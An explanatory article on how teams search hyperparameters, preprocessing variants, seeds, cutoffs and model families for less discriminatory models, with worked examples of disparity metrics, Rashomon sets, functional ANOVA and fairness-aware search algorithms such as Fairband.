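# Searching Model Configurations for Fairness: Hyperparameters, Preprocessing Variants and the Risks of Selection

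## What does it mean to search for a fair model configuration?

To search for a fair model configuration, a team trains many versions of a predictive model, measures how accurate each one is and how differently it treats groups of people, and keeps a version that is acceptable on both counts. Engineers already train many versions routinely, because nobody can tell in advance which settings will predict best. The search for fairness adds a second measurement. Lending is a good example because a lender can later check its predictions of repayment, and a model that refuses one racial group far more often than another can keep people out of housing and credit for years.

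Searching for a fair model configuration would have little point if every prediction problem had a single correct model, so that any step towards equal treatment had to reduce accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that this common assumption is false because so many choices go into a model.

### From raw data to a decision

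A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a personal loan must first decide, before using any data, what counts as failing to repay. The bank could define this as being ninety days late in the first year or as a loss at any point in the loan's life, and the two definitions label different people as bad risks.

The bank must also choose which records to train on. It knows how its past borrowers behaved, but not how the applicants it rejected would have behaved. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, treat this as a missing-data problem. The bank can train on past borrowers alone, or it can add the rejected applicants with estimated outcomes. Coston and colleagues warn that using only past borrowers can mislead badly, especially about fairness, because the bank will use the model on everyone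 who applies.

The team then cleans the data. Where applicants left the income field blank, it can fill in the median income (imputation) or drop those applicants. It can keep age in years or group it into bands (binning). It must choose how to turn occupations into numbers (encoding), and it may drop postcode because it correlates with race. Each combination of these choices produces a different version of the training data, called a *preprocessing variant*.

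After that the team picks a model type, such as logistic regression or a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each type has *hyperparameters*, settings that the team fixes before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree or the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple). Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, distinguish these from a model's parameters, such as the weights in a neural network, which are learned from the data during training. The random forest in their experiments had 18 hyperparameters. Many training algorithms also use random numbers, and changing the seed that generates them can change the resulting model. Finally, the bank chooses a decision cutoff, the highest predicted probability of default at which it will lend, such as 5% or 8%.

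One full set of these choices (data preparation, model type, hyperparameters, seed, cutoff) is a *configuration*. The number of configurations grows fast. Four ways to fill gaps in the data, three encodings, four model types, fifty hyperparameter settings for each type, five seeds and five cutoffs make 60,000 configurations. These require only 12,000 training runs, because changing the cutoff doesn't require retraining.

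The choice between a random forest and a regression can be treated mathematically as a setting, like tree depth. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole modelling process as one function that takes a dataset and a configuration and returns a fitted model. The choice of algorithm, like the choice of features, is then one more setting with a few discrete values. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025), which uses US mortgage data, still separates two directions of search. A vertical search varies the hyperparameters within one family of models, while a horizontal search compares families. The paper recommends horizontal search as a first step that organisations with few resources can manage.

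A search usually leaves the target and the source of the records fixed. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) point out that automated tools mostly cover the modelling stage, while harm can enter at any stage. Their example is a model trained on arrest records to predict reoffending. If policing was biased, arrests mismeasure crime in a way that can't be detected from the data, and all 60,000 configurations would share that fault.

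To compare configurations, a team trains each model on one part of its data and measures accuracy and disparity on a second part, the *validation set*. It uses a third part, the *test set*, only once, to measure the model it has chosen. Researchers often skip the test set. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues split their data 75/25 into training and validation sets, and Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, split theirs 70/30, so both teams measured fairness on the same data that guided the search.

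### Measuring disparity

The simplest measures look only at who gets the loan. The *selection rate* of a group is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision. Two summaries compare the selection rates of a reference group and a protected group:

$$\text{selection-rate gap} = \text{rate}_{\text{reference}} - \text{rate}_{\text{protected}}$$

$$\text{adverse impact ratio} = \frac{\text{rate}_{\text{protected}}}{\text{rate}_{\text{reference}}}$$

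Suppose the bank approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from the reference group and 400 of 1,000 from the protected group. The approval rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the gap is 0.10 and the ratio is 0.80. Papers also call the gap demographic disparity or demographic parity difference, and many take its absolute value so that a gap against either group counts. The same gap can come with a much lower ratio, as when rates of 0.15 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.10 but a ratio of 0.33.

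The 0.80 threshold for this ratio comes from American employment practice. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb for hiring and was never a lending standard. Under the same guidelines, smaller differences may still count as adverse impact, and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers. The agency put the guidelines on its list for rescission in 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), but researchers still use 0.80 as a threshold.

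Selection rates ignore whether the decisions were right. A second family of measures takes repayment into account. The *true positive rate* is the share of applicants who would repay that the bank approves; the *false positive rate* is the share of applicants who would default that it approves anyway. The *equalized odds difference* is the larger of the two gaps between groups:

$$\max\big(\,|TPR_{\text{ref}} - TPR_{\text{prot}}|,\ |FPR_{\text{ref}} - FPR_{\text{prot}}|\,\big)$$

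To continue the example, let 600 applicants in the reference group be people who would repay, against 500 in the protected group.

| | Reference group | Protected group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 450 of 600 (0.75) | 350 of 500 (0.70) | 0.05 |
| Would default, approved | 50 of 400 (0.125) | 50 of 500 (0.10) | 0.025 |
| All approved | 500 of 1,000 (0.50) | 400 of 1,000 (0.40) | 0.10 |

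The equalized odds difference is 0.05, half the selection-rate gap. Some papers use the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap in true positive rates alone. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues also report the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which would be 0.0375 here.

A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay. Its equalized odds difference would be zero, but if 60% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, its selection-rate gap would still be 0.10. Weerts and colleagues conclude more generally that when groups repay at different rates, a perfect predictor cannot have equal selection rates. The choice of measure therefore depends on what one believes about the records. Using equalized odds assumes that the recorded outcomes are a fair standard. Requiring equal selection rates means requiring the model to depart from those outcomes, which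 makes sense if they reflect past injustice. No search algorithm can decide which measure to use, and Perrone and colleagues say explicitly that a person has to.

### The problem in symbols

Write λ for a configuration and Λ for the set of all configurations under consideration. A team that has fixed a *fairness threshold* τ, the largest disparity it will accept, wants to solve

$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\ \text{error}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{disparity}(\lambda) \le \tau$$

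Perrone and colleagues use this form, with an upper limit of 0.05 on the selection-rate gap in their main experiments. A team that uses the adverse impact ratio would instead set a minimum, such as 0.80.

The problem also has a reverse form. Here the team fixes ε, the extra error it will tolerate over the best model, and asks for the least disparity within that allowance:

$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\ \text{disparity}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{error}(\lambda) \le \text{error}_{\text{best}} + \varepsilon$$

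Coston and colleagues prefer this version because a lender may not know how large a difference in risk scores between groups is acceptable, but can easily name an acceptable average default rate. They measure the allowance relative to a model already in use.

Six invented configurations show how the two forms can disagree.

| Configuration | Error | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.180 | 0.12 |
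| B | 0.182 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.185 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.190 | 0.07 |
| E | 0.200 | 0.03 |
| F (approves everyone) | 0.240 | 0.00 |

With a fairness threshold of 0.10, the first form selects B, the most accurate model under the limit. With an accuracy tolerance of 0.005, the reverse form allows A, B and C and selects C, which has the smallest gap of the three. A team that stops at B has met its threshold, but it could have reduced the remaining gap by a third by choosing C and giving up 0.003 in accuracy.

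The reverse form always returns a model, since the best model qualifies, but the model it returns may still treat groups very unequally. The first form guarantees that the chosen model meets the limit on the data at hand, but a useless model can meet it too. Configuration F gives every applicant the same answer, so its selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are all equal across groups. Such models turn up in real searches. Perrone and colleagues note that as regularisation grows without bound, a linear model's weights shrink to zero, its output stops depending on the applicant, and it satisfies all of their fairness definitions.

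A team that does not want to fix either number in advance can look at the *Pareto front*. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration is better on one of the two measures, accuracy and fairness, and at least as good on the other. In the table, D is not on the front because C is better on both. The other five are, including F, and choosing among them requires judging how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in disparity.

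### Ordinary settings and methods that enforce fairness

The formal statement does not restrict where the candidate models come from. They may all be ordinary models that differ in tree depth or in how they handle missing incomes, and that were trained without regard to groups. The team needs group membership only to measure disparity.

A large literature takes a more direct route and builds fairness into the method. Samad and colleagues sort these methods by the stage at which they act:

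- Pre-processing methods alter the training data to weaken the link between group and outcome, for instance by giving some records more weight or by changing labels that look biased.
- In-processing methods change the training objective, usually with a penalty or a constraint on disparity.
- Post-processing methods leave the model alone and adjust its outputs, for example with a different cutoff for each group.

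The term "preprocessing" can be confusing, because a preprocessing variant in the ordinary sense, such as another way to fill in missing incomes, has no fairness aim, although it may well change the disparity. Methods that target fairness directly have drawbacks that an ordinary search avoids. Many in-processing methods work for only one type of model. Group-specific cutoffs require the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision, and Perrone and colleagues caution that this may lead to a legal challenge.

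The two approaches combine easily, because a method that enforces fairness has settings of its own. An in-processing method might minimise

$$\text{prediction loss} + \eta \times \text{disparity penalty}$$

where η = 0 gives ordinary training and a larger η presses harder for equality. A team can search over η just as it searches over tree depth. Perrone and colleagues did something of this kind with two in-processing methods whose results depended heavily on their settings, and tuning found fair models that performed better.

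### Many models, nearly equal accuracy

Ordinary settings, chosen with no thought of fairness, can change the disparity between groups. Black and colleagues explain this by *model multiplicity*, which means that many models can have nearly equal accuracy and still differ in other respects. Two models with the same error rate can make their mistakes on different people. Suppose five men and five women apply for a loan, and three people in each group are creditworthy. One model refuses two of the creditworthy women and gets everyone else right, so it approves three men and one woman. Another refuses one creditworthy woman and one creditworthy man and gets everyone else right, so it approves two men and two women. Both models are 80% accurate.

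Black and colleagues define two models as performing equally well if their scores on a given test set lie within some small margin that suits the context. They argue that as long as a model falls short of the best accuracy any model could reach, another exists with similar accuracy and different predictions. They think these different predictions will very often mean less disparity in practice, though they need not. They call a model that does the same job about as well with less disparity a *less discriminatory algorithm*, after a similar idea in US discrimination law. They also concede that a baseline that makes few mistakes leaves few to redistribute, however unequal its decisions are.

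*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) lists "Rashomon effect" and "predictive multiplicity" as other names for the phenomenon. The first of these gives the *Rashomon set* its name, meaning all models of a given kind whose error lies within a stated tolerance of the best. In the notation of Ewald and colleagues, with R for expected error and 𝓕 for the kind of model,

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le R(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

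In the table of six, a tolerance of 0.005 gives the set A, B and C. The reverse form of the problem is a search of this set for its least unequal member. In practice, a search covers only part of such a set. Ewald and colleagues observe that the models a team can reach by changing settings on one dataset are generally only some of the good models of that type, so a fairer model may exist that no available setting produces.

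Even among the models a search can reach, those with similar accuracy can differ in fairness. When Perrone and colleagues trained random forests to predict reoffending, one configuration had an accuracy of 0.69 and a disparity of 0.13, and another had an accuracy of 0.67 and a disparity of 0.04. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested five types of model on six prediction tasks. Among configurations within one percentage point of the top accuracy, equal opportunity differences ranged from below 1% to 23% across all the tasks, though the range within a single task was often narrower.

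All these disparity figures come from finite samples, and *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) reports variance high enough to make conclusions about fairness unreliable. A team that trains hundreds of models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap will therefore tend to choose a model whose gap looks small partly by chance, an effect called the winner's curse.

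## Which modelling choices change how fair a model is?

A modelling choice changes a group metric when it alters decisions for one group more than for another. Many ordinary choices can have this effect because groups differ in size, income and how often their records have missing values. Earlier researchers mostly studied these choices one at a time, as Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022) did in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*. That approach can't show which choices matter most or whether the effect of one depends on another, so Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) varied nine choices together in *One Model Many Scores*.

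### Nine choices at once

Simson and colleagues used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which the analyst lists the plausible options at each step, runs every combination, and looks at the whole distribution of results. They applied it to models that predicted who has public health insurance, using US census survey data on people under 65 with yearly incomes below $30,000. They treated race as the protected attribute and measured disparity with the equalized odds difference.

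| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Features left out | none; race; sex; both |
| Racial groups left out of training | none; the smallest; the two smallest; all but the two largest; "some other race" |
| Scaling of numerical features | no; yes |
| Age | exact; bands of 10 years; three or four groups of equal size |
| Income | exact; bands of $10,000; three or four groups of equal size |
| Encoding of ordered categories | one column per category; one number per category |
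| Model type | logistic regression; elastic net; random forest; gradient boosting |
| Stratification of the train-test split | none; by outcome; by race; by both |
| Cutoff | a score of 0.5; class only the lowest-scoring 10% or 25% as uninsured |

A stratified split keeps the proportions of some category the same in the training and test data. Multiplying the numbers of options gives 61,440 configurations, all with default hyperparameters.

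Disparity, measured by the equalized odds difference, ranged from 0 to 1, the measure's full range. Accuracy ranged from 0.419 to 0.722, and its correlation with disparity was only 0.19. The correlation was 0.15 for the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds. Better-performing configurations were therefore slightly less fair on average. But most configurations had similar F1 scores and very different disparities, which suggests that a team could reduce disparity without losing performance.

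### Dividing up the variation

To find out which choices produced this spread, Simson and colleagues used functional analysis of variance. It writes the disparity of a configuration λ as a sum of parts:

$$f(\lambda) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(\lambda_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(\lambda_i, \lambda_j) + \dots$$

Here f₀ is the average disparity over all configurations, fᵢ is how much that average shifts when choice i takes a particular option, and fᵢⱼ is what choices i and j add together beyond their separate effects. The importance of a term is its variance divided by the total variance.

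Suppose a bank varies only the model type and the cutoff, and measures these selection-rate gaps:

| | Cutoff 5% | Cutoff 8% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Random forest | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Model type accounts for 80% of the variance. The cutoff on its own accounts for none, since the gap averages 0.05 at both cutoffs. The interaction between the two accounts for the remaining 20%, because raising the cutoff widens the gap for the regression and narrows it for the forest. An analyst who varied only the cutoff and averaged the results across models would wrongly conclude that it makes no difference.

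In the insurance data, three effects account for 77% of the variation in fairness: the stratification of the split (importance 0.375), its interaction with the cutoff (0.313), and the cutoff alone (0.081). None of the other 508 possible effects and interactions among the nine choices had an importance above 0.008. Classing only the lowest-scoring 10% as uninsured gave the least fair models when the split was stratified by outcome, but the fairest on average under every other stratification.

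A team may not need the full grid to learn this much. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis on random samples of the results. With 1% of the grid, about 614 configurations, the importance values had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full grid. Their rank correlation was only 0.53, rising to 0.94 with a 20% sample. A small sample finds the few large effects but can't rank the many small ones. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that importance scores computed from a surrogate, a second model fitted to predict the results from the settings, can be inaccurate if the surrogate misses the real pattern.

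### Very small groups and the range from 0 to 1

Very small racial groups probably explain much of the wide range of disparities. The data include nine racial groups, and the metric is the largest gap between any two. The smallest group made up 0.01% of the training data, and the next smallest about 0.32%.

In a test set of 30,000 people, a group that makes up 0.01% has three people. If only one of them has public insurance, the group's true positive rate can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the rate in every other group is 0.60. The equalized odds difference is then at least 0.40 if the model classifies that one person correctly and at least 0.60 if it does not. A difference of exactly 1 requires a rate of 1 in one group and 0 in another, which is very unlikely for large groups but can easily happen in groups of a few people. A difference of exactly 0 across nine groups most likely comes from a model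 that makes the same prediction for everyone.

The same mechanism may explain why the split ranked first. Stratification changes which people end up in the test set. If all configurations with the same stratification option share a test set, one hard-to-classify person from a tiny group can shift the disparity of thousands of configurations at once. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis five times with new random seeds and found a similar spread and similar importance values. These repeats don't rule out this explanation, because the split would still rank as important even if a different option came out worst each time. Noise from tiny groups would also weaken the correlation between disparity and accuracy.

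The study gives good reason to examine modelling choices in combination, but it does not establish that ordinary choices can move the gap between two large groups from 0 to 1. Merging the minorities into one group would make the metric more stable, but in a second study of the same models, merging consistently hid unequal treatment among those minorities. Simson and colleagues claim only that these decisions can matter, because they examined a single use case.

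### Rows, features and missing values

The earliest choices in the pipeline determine what a model can learn about each group. Dropping race as a feature seldom removes the information, because other features, such as postcode, correlate with race. Dropping it can also make outcomes worse for the group the change is meant to protect. When Samad and colleagues trained mortgage models with and without race, including it often lowered the denial rate for Black applicants, notably in random forests, single decision trees and naive Bayes models (which treat features as independent). This may be because a model given race can learn that the same feature predicts repayment differently in different groups. But the mortgage data don't include repayment, so Samad and colleagues had to assume that every approved loan was repaid and every refused one would have defaulted. Their results therefore can't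 show whether the extra approvals were sound.

If a small group is left out of the training data, the model's predictions for its members rely on patterns learned from other people. In the insurance study, keeping only the two largest racial groups discarded 27% of the training data, yet this choice was not part of any of the ten most important effects. Because the metric is noisy, this is weak evidence that excluding small groups is harmless.

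Missing values affect groups differently when one group has more of them. Suppose 20% of protected applicants and 5% of reference applicants leave the income field blank. If the bank fills in the overall median, and most of these applicants earn less than that, it overstates income for four times as large a share of the protected group. This tends to narrow the selection-rate gap. If the bank instead deletes incomplete records from the training data, it loses 20% of its examples from the protected group and 5% from the reference group.

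The evidence does not favour one treatment of missing values in every case. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) compared deletion with imputation for six model types and warned that imputing with a predictive model can amplify patterns already in the data. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, the researchers concluded that rows with missing values were fairer than the rest, which is a reason to keep them. But the review also reports that imputation gave lower fairness than deletion, though higher accuracy. Another experiment varied the imputation method, the classification algorithm and the percentage of missing values together, and found that the effect of imputation depended on the algorithm.

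*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) found that changing the imputation method in medical data could reverse the conclusion about which model was fair. In such data, a missing test result may reflect how a patient came into contact with the health system. Imputation also alters the data used for evaluation, so trying several methods helps a team choose a fairer one only if values will go missing in the same way after deployment.

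*Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (2023) proves that imputing missing values before training can lower the highest accuracy any model can then reach under a fairness constraint. This can happen whenever missingness is informative, meaning that whether a value is missing helps to predict the outcome. The loss grows with the mutual information between the pattern of missing values and the outcome, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. For example, if applicants who leave income blank default more often, filling in the median hides which applicants left it blank. A team can keep this information by adding a column that marks which values were missing.

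### Binning and encoding

Binning gives everyone within a band the same value. With bands of $10,000, an applicant who earns $20,100 gets the same income value as one who earns $29,900. If protected applicants cluster near the bottom of the band and reference applicants near the top, binning helps the first group and hurts the second. Encoding also imposes a structure on categories. Numbering education levels from 1 to 5 makes a linear model treat each step as equally large, whereas a separate column for each level lets it learn separate effects.

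Both mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence that either has a large effect. In the insurance study, income binning appeared among the ten most important effects only in combination with other choices, mainly model type and cutoff, and those combinations had importances of 0.007 or less. Encoding and age binning did not appear in the top ten at all.

### The train-test split

Changing the split between training and test data changes both the examples a model learns from and the people used to judge it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) measured the effect by repeatedly resampling two datasets common in fairness research. These were COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended, and German Credit, which has only 1,000 records. Overall error was similar from run to run, but error rates within subgroups varied widely. For German Credit, estimates of error still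 had very high variance after training 1,001,000 random forests (1,001 runs on each of 1,000 splits).

On COMPAS, individual models could look quite unfair, but their average behaviour was close to fair. A disparity measured on one split of a small dataset may therefore reflect the split more than the modelling method, and a team that compares configurations on different splits can mistake a lucky split for a good configuration.

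### Model family and architecture

For their horizontal search, Samad and colleagues compared five model families on 2021 mortgage applications. The gaps between White and Black applicants varied greatly:

| Model family | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6% | 10% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 5% | 4% |
| Single decision tree | 11% | 17% |
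| Naive Bayes | 14% | 5% |
| Random forest | 24% | 43% |

The random forest had the highest median accuracy, above 67%, and by far the largest gaps. The figures in this table are easy to misread because a "positive" is a denied loan, so a true positive is a correctly predicted denial. Samad and colleagues interpret some of the random forest's gaps as unfavourable to White applicants, although it denied Black applicants more often than the other models did.

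Each family also had only one set of hyperparameters, which is a poor guide to the whole family. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues trained many configurations per family to predict high income, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women ranged from 4.8% to 32.3% for random forests and from 0.1% to 23.0% for logistic regression. Because these ranges overlap so much, comparing one model from each family could easily rank the families in the wrong order. A horizontal search takes little compute, but it needs to include several settings per family before it can rule a family out.

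In neural networks, architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations) is the equivalent of model family. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) trained 29 architectures in 355 runs to match photographs of the same face. They measured how many wrong faces the model ranked above the right one, and compared the average for men with the average for women. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and the gap between these averages was only 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other, so the most accurate architecture was not reliably a fair one.

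They then searched over 729 variants of one strong architecture together with its training settings. On VGGFace2, one of their two datasets, the best variant reduced the disparity from 0.27 to 0.23 but raised the error from 3.56% to 3.66%. On CelebA, the other dataset, one of the new architectures reached a disparity of 0.03 after the researchers randomly changed some training labels for the group that the model recognised better. The same treatment more than doubled the disparity of two other new architectures, to 5.46 and 4.50, and raised their error above 12%. The 0.03 therefore looks more like a lucky combination of architecture and label changes than a dependable property of the architecture.

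A later paper, *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024), widened the search to cover both architecture and the mix of groups in each training batch. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) studied systems that detect fake faces, such as printed photographs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had a gap of 0.13% between African and East Asian subjects, compared with 0.75% in an earlier study of older methods. But a small transformer trained from scratch had an error rate 3.3 times as high for one ethnic group as for another. The paper attributes the smaller gap to architecture and pretraining together, which counts against the claim by Dooley and colleagues that bias is inherent in architectures.

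### Hyperparameters and regularisation

Perrone and colleagues applied functional analysis of variance to hyperparameters, using 1,000 random configurations for each pairing of algorithm and dataset. The settings that limit a model's complexity had the most effect on the selection-rate gap. These were the maximum tree depth in random forests, the strength of the penalty on weights in linear models, either a similar penalty or the number of trees in gradient-boosted trees, and the learning rate in neural networks. The learning rate limits how far a network can adapt in a fixed number of passes through the data. When they fixed the most important setting at its default, fewer configurations met the fairness limit.

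They suggest an explanation that is easiest to follow in a linear model. Suppose the model approves an applicant whose score w·x is at least zero, and group membership S is one of the features, unrelated to the others, with weight w_S. Changing only an applicant's group then shifts the score by w_S. The decision changes only for people whose scores are that close to the cutoff, so

$$\text{selection-rate gap} \le P(-w_S \le w \cdot x < 0 \mid S = 0)$$

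A stronger penalty shrinks the group feature's weight, w_S, and so narrows the band of scores in which group membership can decide the outcome. If the model has no group feature, the penalty acts in the same way on the weights of features that correlate with group. As the penalty grows without limit, the model becomes useless because it ignores every applicant's record.

Experiments by Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues show that limiting complexity can also make a model less fair. The researchers clustered configurations by accuracy and disparity, then fitted small decision trees to find the hyperparameters that separated the clusters. For random forests, 170 of the 180 explanatory trees used the number of features considered at each split, and 160 used the minimum share of the data in each leaf, or end point, of the forest's trees. Considering fewer features at each split was associated with larger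 disparities. A high minimum leaf size can also disadvantage a small group, because its members must share leaves with many other people and each leaf predicts the outcome most common among the people in it.

The two studies' results probably differ because "regularisation" covers settings with different effects. A penalty on weights reduces a model's reliance on group membership, whereas large leaves in a decision tree erase the details that distinguish a minority. The studies also measured disparity differently, since Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used gaps in true and false positive rates. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Perrone and colleagues report similar importance rankings for the true positive rate gap. Teams should vary regularisation settings and measure the result instead of assuming that simpler models are fairer.

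The size of the effect also depends on the task and the algorithm. For support vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible margin, no hyperparameter influenced disparity consistently across datasets. When discriminant analysis predicted reoffending with 96% to 97% accuracy, the gap in true positive rates between racial groups never exceeded 0.5%. With logistic regression at about the same accuracy on the same task, the gap ranged from zero to 5.1% depending on the settings.

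### Random seeds

Changing a model's random seed can substantially change a disparity, even though the seed has no meaning as a design choice. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) separated two things that a seed controls in a neural network, the starting weights and the order of the training data. They trained a small network to predict income, with 50 runs per condition, and measured the disparity between men and women after each pass through the data.

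Disparities rose and fell together in runs that shared the data order but started from different weights, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.04 for runs that shared only the starting weights. The order of the data therefore caused nearly all of the variation. High-earning women were the rarest category in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed during training was almost twice that of any other category. Overall performance stayed fairly stable throughout.

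The most recent batches of data had the strongest influence. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more pass, with equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women in the last batches. This reduced the disparity about as well as established fairness methods did. A different order increased the disparity while keeping overall accuracy, so someone could use data order to make a model less fair without visibly hurting its performance. The researchers also found that disparities at different points within one run had nearly the same distribution as disparities across separate runs, so a team can estimate the variation from seeds with about the computation of one run instead of 50.

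Later studies confirm that seeds affect some groups more than others. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that a new seed could change predictions of text toxicity far more for some demographic groups than for others, and that adding fairness constraints made this worse even as the usual disparity scores improved. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a speech model with six seeds. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, results varied across seeds 2.7 times as widely as the confidence interval from a single run would suggest. Such an interval reflects only uncertainty about the test speakers, not uncertainty from training.

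Seeds matter much less when a method makes little use of random numbers. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a post-processing method on an early-warning system. The results for gender and residency were identical for all 20 seeds, and only the result for the smallest age group varied, by at most 0.005. The group sizes in the dataset determined which group the method favoured, so the seed could not affect that choice.

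### The decision cutoff

The cutoff is the last choice in the pipeline and the easiest to change. It affects disparity because groups have different distributions of scores. Suppose 30% of reference applicants and 15% of protected applicants have a predicted default risk below 5%, and 60% and 50% have a predicted risk below 8%. Without any change to the model, raising the cutoff from 5% to 8% narrows the selection-rate gap from 0.15 to 0.10 and lifts the adverse impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold. It also doubles lending to the reference group and more than triples it to the protected group, and the added loans are riskier. A bank with a fixed amount to lend might not have this option, so a team should compare configurations at cutoffs it could use.

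### Settings in language models

A team can use a language model as a classifier by writing each person's record as text and asking for a yes-or-no answer. The configuration then also includes the wording of the prompt, the worked examples in it, the temperature (how randomly the model chooses words), and any fine-tuning (further training on data from the task).

Fine-tuning appears to make large language models fairer than in-context learning, where the model sees only a few examples in the prompt. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that fine-tuned models did significantly better in 72.2% of the fairness comparisons. Correcting the training data for bias before fine-tuning, using a preprocessing method developed for conventional models, improved the results further.

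The wording of a prompt can affect fairness even when its meaning stays the same. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) found that models answered equivalent questions inconsistently when the phrasing changed or when the questions came from different groups of users, and that some groups received more variable answers than others. Rewriting prompts in neutral language reduced the differences, as did taking the majority answer from several attempts. Teams can also tune which examples the prompt includes. *SMITE* (2025) selects them for group fairness at prediction time, which slows each prediction.

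Temperature is the setting most likely to mislead a search. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varied it for 12 models that made judicial decisions. At higher temperatures, the decisions were much less consistent, and fewer of the tested characteristics showed a statistically significant bias. The paper suggests that randomness was hiding the bias, since noise makes a fixed difference between groups harder to detect. A search for the fewest significant disparities would therefore favour a high temperature and select a model whose decisions are more arbitrary and perhaps just as biased.

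## How do search algorithms look for fair configurations?

Modelling choices interact, so a team has to test combinations of settings, but there are usually far too many to train them all. A search algorithm determines which configurations to train and how much computing time each one gets. Every such algorithm repeatedly proposes a configuration, trains it, and measures its performance and disparity on the validation set. More elaborate algorithms use the results so far to choose what to try next. Measuring disparity takes little extra computation because it uses the same predictions as measuring accuracy.

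### Grid and random search

Grid search takes a short list of values for each setting and trains a model with every combination, which is feasible only for a few settings. Random search draws a value for each setting at random and stops when the budget runs out. It usually finds better configurations than grid search in the same number of training runs, because often only a few settings matter. A grid of three tree depths and three learning rates tests only three depths in nine runs, while nine random draws can test nine.

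Either method can serve a fairness search if the team records disparity next to accuracy. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, call one version of this Fair Random Search. It draws configurations exactly as ordinary random search does, but ranks the trained models by a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{performance} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{fairness}$$

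Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. When α = 1, fairness drops out of the formula. Cruz and colleagues set α to 0.5 unless they say otherwise.

A weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose one model scores 0.80 on performance and 0.20 on fairness, another scores 0.20 and 0.80, and a third scores 0.45 on both. The third is on the Pareto front because each of the others is worse on one measure. But its weighted score is 0.45 at any weight, while one of the other two always scores at least 0.50, so the weighted sum never selects it. Cruz and colleagues accept this risk because the fronts they plotted mostly bulged outwards, and every model on a front of that shape has the highest weighted score at some weight.

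### Successive halving and Fairband

Random search trains poor configurations as much as promising ones. Successive halving avoids this by training many configurations on a small part of the data, discarding the worse half, doubling the data for the rest, and repeating until one remains. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues adapted this method to fairness in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020). Their algorithm, Fairband, ranks the configurations on the weighted sum in every round.

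Fairband can use a fixed weight or adjust it automatically. The automatic version, FB-auto, recalculates the weight in each round from the average scores of the configurations still in the running:

$$\alpha = 0.5 \cdot (\text{mean fairness} - \text{mean performance}) + 0.5$$

If the current models perform well but treat groups unequally, α falls below 0.5 and fairness counts for more. If they are fair but perform badly, α rises.

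Suppose a team trains four configurations on a quarter of its data. Their mean performance is 0.60 and their mean fairness is 0.40, so α is 0.40.

| Configuration | Performance | Fairness | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The algorithm keeps B and C and trains both on half the data. Say B now scores 0.76 on performance and 0.30 on fairness, and C scores 0.64 and 0.60. The new weight is 0.375, which gives B a combined score of 0.47 and C 0.62, so only C is trained on all the data. A search that ranked by performance alone would have kept A and B and dropped C in the first round. Each round uses as much data as one full training run, so the search takes the equivalent of three full runs instead of four, and this difference grows quickly with more configurations.

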